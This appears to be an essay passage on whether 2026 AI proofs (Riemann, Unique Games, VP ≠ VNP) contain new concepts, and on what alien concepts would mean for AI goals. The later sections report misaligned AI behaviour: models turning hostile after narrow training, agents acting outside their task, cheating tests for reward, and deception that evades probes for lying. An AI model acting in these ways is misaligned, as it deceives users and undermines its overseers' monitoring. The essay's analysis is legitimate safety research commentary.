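Zador acknowledges that the method is crude. It assigns each file to a single field, and for two of the other proofs it assigned fields even more roughly. Five proofs are also too few to distinguish differences between AI and human work from differences between the theorems. Someone proving a result about fluid flow has less reason to draw on a dozen fields, whether or not they use AI.

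The map also couldn't reveal a new concept, because it assigns every file to one of 35 existing fields. It would put an idea that belonged to none of them in the field with the most similar vocabulary.

### Other proofs that combined or extended human work

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart. Nine dots in a line can form eight such pairs, while a three-by-three grid forms twelve. Erdős believed that for large numbers of dots, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of dots, but the model found arrangements that exceed his limit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the disproof the only interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously. Timothy Gowers wrote that the model had used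 "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

Claude's first major result on the zeta function also extended earlier work. In August, Claude raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros with real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote that Claude had drawn on decades of research by mathematicians. The company said it didn't expect the same techniques to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the number theorist James Maynard saw no route from them to the full hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself do the checking. Few human mathematicians could test that many approaches to one problem, so search probably accounts for part of the success.

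Experts have said less about the ideas in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time if an outside force pushes the fluid. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes a dispute over how much credit for the result belonged to the mathematicians involved and how much to AI. One of those mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster, called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue used human chess knowledge and beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching more deeply than he could, so the comparison doesn't imply that the proof contains new concepts.

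On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The theorem concerns two ways of getting a number from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are efficient ways to compute the determinant of larger tables, but the theorem rules out computing the permanent efficiently using only additions and multiplications. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow calls it the most important result in computational complexity of the year so far.

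Anthropic's proof shows that for an *n*-by-*n* table, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant *c*. With *c* = 1 and logarithms to base 2, this equals $n^3$ when *n* is $2^{27}$ and $n^{10}$ when *n* is $2^{1000}$. The power keeps rising, so no fixed power of *n* is enough. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the best known method takes around $2^n$ operations. The theorem was evidently within reach of both companies' models, but the bounds don't reveal whether the proofs needed a new concept.

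The next day, OpenAI also settled how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices must grow with their size. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme repeatedly takes about $n^{2.79}$ operations for *n*-by-*n* matrices. In October, OpenAI had shown that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for large enough matrices, and in November it proved that no method can achieve a lower one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than P ≠ NP. His surprise shows how hard experts thought the problem was, but it is a poor guide to what the proof contains, because experts had also thought that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would take new concepts.

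### A strange code in the Unique Games proof

The most explicit expert report of a new idea concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in its October release. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than standard methods give is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him on the night of the release.

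She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In this field, a code turns a short answer into a long table that a checker can test by looking at only a few entries. In the standard "long code", the table for answer number *i* lists every possible string of zeros and ones, each with its *i*-th digit. A noise test looks up a random string, flips each digit with a probability of, say, 1%, and looks up the new string. In a genuine table, the entry changes 1% of the time. If the table instead gave the majority digit of each long string, the entry would change about 6% of the time, so the test can distinguish the two tables.

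Moshkovitz called OpenAI's code a "crazy recursive construction" and "alien craziness", and wrote that it was neither the long code nor a known alternative, the short code. Her account is much stronger evidence of a new concept than Dunn's description of the quasi-Riemann proof, because an expert looked for the familiar tools and found something else.

It's still a first impression, formed within hours. Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant. She had to ask an OpenAI model to piece together the basic claims about the construction from different parts of the text, so some of the strangeness may come from the writing. The code is also a new member of a known family, with a familiar kind of test. It would count as a new concept by the test of reuse only if it became a tool that researchers apply to other problems.

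Even then, the theorem might not require it. Moshkovitz thought there might be another proof that uses a more natural code. A proof that uses only old concepts shows that a theorem doesn't need new ones, but using a new concept in a proof doesn't show that the theorem needs it.

### What an undigested proof could hide

Some critics think an argument nobody understands should not count as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the sequel to *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By this definition, an argument that depended on an unteachable concept could never be a proof, even if Lean accepted every step. Tao doesn't go as far, but in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians he argued that mathematicians should care less about being first and more about digesting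 results. McBurnett quotes his hope that each theorem will get "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Lean requires an explicit definition for every term that isn't built in, so a Lean proof can't contain a concept that nobody could write down. But people may be able to read a definition without seeing its use. The theorems in the original Riemann release depend on 1,484,729 declarations, such as definitions and lemmas, and a powerful new abstraction could be among them under an uninformative name. To find it, researchers could look for definitions that many later steps use but that have no counterpart in the literature. The shorter versions leave less to search, and Liu's account makes such a hidden abstraction less likely, but 700 pages is still a lot to understand in a week.

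A first proof may also lack a concept that would make it much simpler. AlphaProof solved one olympiad problem by working through a long list of cases instead of proving general facts, as people would have. A long AI proof could likewise use brute force in place of an idea nobody has found yet. The new concept would then come later, from whoever simplified the proof.

The published proofs also show only AI's successes, which may have come first on the problems that old ideas could solve. This selection bias matters less for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that before AI solved it, people had named it more often than any other problem as a warning sign of very capable AI.

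Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. In both cases, it is hard to trace where the idea came from. AlphaGo's move could have come from its network or its search, and the length of the chain of theta lifts could have come from Claude's pretraining, its reinforcement learning, a long search during the project or Alpöge's guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published enough about how they trained these models for outsiders to tell. Researchers would need the base models and a record of the failed attempts to find out whether reinforcement learning supplied any of the ideas.

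## Arguments over whether unfamiliar concepts must follow, and what they would mean for a model's goals

The AI proofs of 2026 show that existing concepts are enough to prove more than experts expected, but not that they will always be enough. Some researchers argue on general grounds that a sufficiently optimised system must end up with concepts that people lack. If they are right, it matters which concepts change, because an unfamiliar way of thinking about prime numbers is much less worrying than an unfamiliar idea of harm.

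### The argument for necessity

The argument runs as follows:

1. Human concepts suit human limits, such as a small working memory and particular senses and needs.
2. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward, whether or not people would think of it.
3. Beyond human skill, what works best need not be anything people would think of.
4. Enough optimisation will therefore produce non-human concepts.

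Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, come closest to making the whole argument. They think it very unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for reasoning, and expect systems to discover better ones from experience. They also argue that a system judged by human experts can't discover strategies that the experts underrate, so they would rather judge its answers by measured results, such as the strength of a new material. They write that a model trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained to reason like people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They add that people needed experiments to get beyond each of these ways of thinking.

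Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches a stronger conclusion in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". His example is GPT-3, a 2020 model that only predicted text, so in his view alien concepts don't depend on reinforcement learning or superhuman skill.

### How well the premises hold up

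Human concepts are partly suited to human limits. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on AI interpretability, points out that there may be many ways to divide up the world, and that people's needs and brains influence which one they choose. AlphaZero has no human needs, yet it learned human concepts such as piece values and king safety. Models also have limits, such as the token limit that led Abdulsalam and colleagues' model to develop macros. We should expect a learner with different limits to find some different shortcuts, but not to replace every human concept.

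Reward favours whatever works, but only among the approaches a model tries. A pass/fail reward also doesn't push the model away from human concepts that still solve the problem.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from "need not be" to "will". Closing it would require showing that the best methods use concepts people lack and that training can find them. Silver and Sutton write that new theorems lie beyond existing human data. That is true, but the quasi-Riemann proof shows that the concepts needed to prove a new theorem may already be in the literature. They also write that AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more, proves theorems quite differently from mathematicians. In at least one olympiad problem, though, the difference came from checking many cases rather than from new concepts.

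Silver and Sutton's history of physics is better support. Physicists have repeatedly needed new concepts and will probably need more. But people invented all of those concepts and taught them to others, so the history supports expecting new teachable concepts but is little evidence about unteachable ones.

The argument also has no threshold for how much optimisation is enough. Without one, no result could count against it, because a system that still used human concepts might need more training.

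### Do different learners find the same concepts?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads many kinds of learner to the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when this is guaranteed for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables.

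Suppose the observations are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature has two useful properties:

- **Mediation:** once an agent knows the temperature, the state of one part gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. They prove that if Alice's variable $\Lambda_A$ is natural, any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation must determine it. The exact case has a short proof. Redundancy means that

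$$\Lambda_A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

For any fixed value of Bob's variable, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But the two are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's variable therefore corresponds to exactly one value of Alice's. Even if Bob thinks about gases in a completely different way, his variable still determines the temperature.

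Many useful concepts aren't natural latents. A coin's bias mediates between two flips, but nobody can work out the bias from one flip. With batches of a thousand flips, each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, and the theorem has an approximate version for such cases. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist.

A more serious problem here is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If a superhuman system can predict something that people can't, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the concepts it uses correspond to any of ours. Even where a translation exists, it may be too long to use. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts.

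Evidence of convergence in real networks is mixed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examines reports that larger networks represent the world more alike. Common similarity scores rise by chance when networks are wider or have more layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling one network's examples, so that any remaining similarity had to be accidental. Correcting for it removed most of the trend in overall similarity.

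Examples that were neighbours in one network, such as dogs and wolves, still tended to be neighbours in the others, though the distances between them did not match. Chance agreement is a smaller problem for this measure. If each of 1,001 examples has ten nearest neighbours, two unrelated networks will share about 1% of them, however wide the networks are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so they consider that question open.

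*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models converge in how they represent their inputs but not in how they reason about them. On a scale where 1 means identical, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so some of the similarity comes from the shared architecture.

Even clear convergence among such models would be weak evidence about superhuman concepts, because those models all learned from human data. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess without human games. Its rediscovery of human chess concepts supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. However, Schut and colleagues also found concepts in its later layers which suggest that a stronger player picks up patterns people have missed.

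### The cost of inventing a concept

A model has little to gain from a new concept when a known one will do. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* notes that new abstractions take computation to develop and may be slower to use. A physicist could in principle calculate a cannonball's path with quantum mechanics, but Newton's mechanics takes far less computation. Suppose a new concept shortens a typical solution from 1,000 tokens to 100, but finding it takes 9 billion tokens of failed attempts. The model would have to solve ten million problems with the concept to save as many tokens as the search used.

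RLVR doesn't make this trade-off. Unless a token limit or a penalty makes length matter, a short solution gets no more reward than a long one. The update also gives no credit for savings on problems that haven't yet come up in training. A new concept therefore has to improve some rollouts almost as soon as it appears, which makes known concepts even harder to displace than the arithmetic suggests.

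But this reasoning applies only while a known concept works. When every familiar approach fails, there is no easier option to fall back on, and a developer with more computing power can search for longer. According to the essay, an advanced concept can also make many problems easier at once, and the effort required will probably matter less as systems become more capable. That effort is therefore a good reason to expect new concepts to arrive late, but not to rule them out.

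### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a different reason to expect familiar concepts, at least in a model's character. Representing what a person believes and wants helps predict what they will write next, so pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional. On this account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

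Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad bad effects. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests began expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code suggests a malicious character if nobody requested it, but an obedient one if the user did.

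Researchers found that the feature that most strongly controlled this change in OpenAI's GPT-4o also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. GPT-4o had therefore gone wrong through a concept it had learned from people. This counts against the most general form of Yudkowsky's claim, although a model can contain both human and alien concepts.

Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concern things like refusals and the chat template. But Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be finding mainly the reused ones.

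The persona account is most convincing for conversational training, because developers reward answers that a helpful person might give. Months of training to pass software tests or complete proofs need not preserve a persona. Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning from random weights, as in AlphaZero, produces goal-directed behaviour without personas, and that much more post-training could do the same in a language model. Their impression is that their account did not become noticeably less accurate in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

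The account also places little limit on what a model can discover. An honest mathematician can invent a strange new concept and remain honest.

### Pachocki's warning about further training

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is less confident that inherited values will last. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026), he writes that smarter machines work on higher-level concepts and in environments less like those they trained in, so the values they learned may not carry over. He doesn't claim that models already use concepts people can't learn. Higher-level concepts can still be human ones, since people invented both arithmetic and group theory, which is higher-level.

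He describes two main ways to give a model good values. One is to reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This often works, but it depends on which situations the training covers. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had been taught.

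The other method relies on good behaviour that the model has learned from pretraining text, as in Pachocki's example of the persona selection model. He writes that this method doesn't hold up well under further optimisation. If a model with generally good values is trained hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, bending its good-sounding thoughts to reach the goal. He thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably show this, but the essay doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so greater capability doesn't always make alignment worse.

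Motivated reasoning doesn't require a new concept. An employee who pads an expense claim and calls it fair compensation still has an ordinary concept of honesty. A model could likewise become dangerous while using only human concepts.

### Concepts for solving problems and concepts for choosing goals

A language model could develop a new concept for mathematics while its concepts of honesty and harm stay human, because the two kinds of concept receive different feedback. A model's proofs fail if it misunderstands prime numbers, but they can still pass if it misunderstands harm. Yudkowsky argues more generally in *AGI Ruin* that false beliefs are corrected by contact with reality, but a goal that matches the reward in training and diverges from it in new situations is not.

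He considers this a reason for pessimism, though it is also partly reassuring, because RLVR on mathematics puts little direct pressure on a model to replace its human concept of harm. But it also does little to repair that concept if something else distorts it.

Yudkowsky expects concepts related to goals to be among the least human. In a reply to Wentworth's post, he writes that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's workings. "Easy to understand" is one example, since a system with nothing like effort might not have the concept. He puts human values and corrigibility (roughly, the willingness to accept correction) in the same group. Harm seems to belong partly in each group. A broken leg is a fact about the environment, but losing control over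 one's future is harmful largely because of how people think and feel.

Pretraining weakens this argument for language models. People constantly write about effort, values and regret, so a model has to represent these ideas to predict the text, however the model itself works. A system without pretraining would lack this advantage and would start with no human concept of honesty to preserve. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Silver's new company, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pretraining or human data.

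However, human concepts aren't enough to make a model safe. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that a model trained on text learns how people judge things, including their mistakes. If people can't tell a papier-mâché tree from a real one, a model that aims for their idea of a tree may give them a papier-mâché one. A human concept of harm could fail in the same way once a model can find harms that people don't recognise.

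### How new concepts could affect a model's goals

New concepts could change how a model behaves even if its concept of harm stayed the same. Suppose a model that designs drugs has learned to reason about a biological quantity that no doctor has named, but its concept of harm came from text about pain, injury and death. If a drug disrupted that quantity without causing any familiar symptom, the model might not recognize the drug as harmful. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns of a more extreme case, in which a system revises its picture of the world so thoroughly that it no longer has the category "human being", and safety rules about human beings lose their meaning.

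Reward can also act on goals directly. If a program can pass its tests by cheating, a model that refuses to cheat will get less reward, so training will favour rollouts in which its concept of honesty has less influence. Marks and colleagues describe a subtler possibility. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, it deceives people although neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know what happened. Researchers who searched its activations for the concept of lying might then find nothing.

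A model's problem-solving and values depend on the same weights, so an update that improves one can disturb the other. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects on a model's values. In the most closely studied case, though, the training strengthened an existing human concept rather than creating a new one.

These studies give some evidence that training can weaken or redirect human values, but none shows a new problem-solving concept changing what a model treats as harmful. Researchers could test for this by fitting a probe for deception or harm on a base model and applying it to the same model after long RLVR. If the probe still worked on familiar cases but failed on cases that depended on a concept the model had formed during training, that would suggest the old concept of harm didn't cover the new cases.

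Such tests would be more valuable if written reasoning became less informative. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought, partly because the models can do more without writing anything down. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret. They propose adjusting the reward whenever people show concern or distress, which could correct many mistakes but would miss harm that people hadn't noticed.

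People also disagree about how dangerous unfamiliar goals would be. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He thinks such motivations are a serious problem mainly in systems that pursue long-term outcomes extremely hard, and that developers don't need to build those. A model with an odd concept of harm might then still check proofs safely. But developers would need to know which inputs matter, which becomes harder if, as Pachocki expects, more capable models work in situations increasingly unlike their training.
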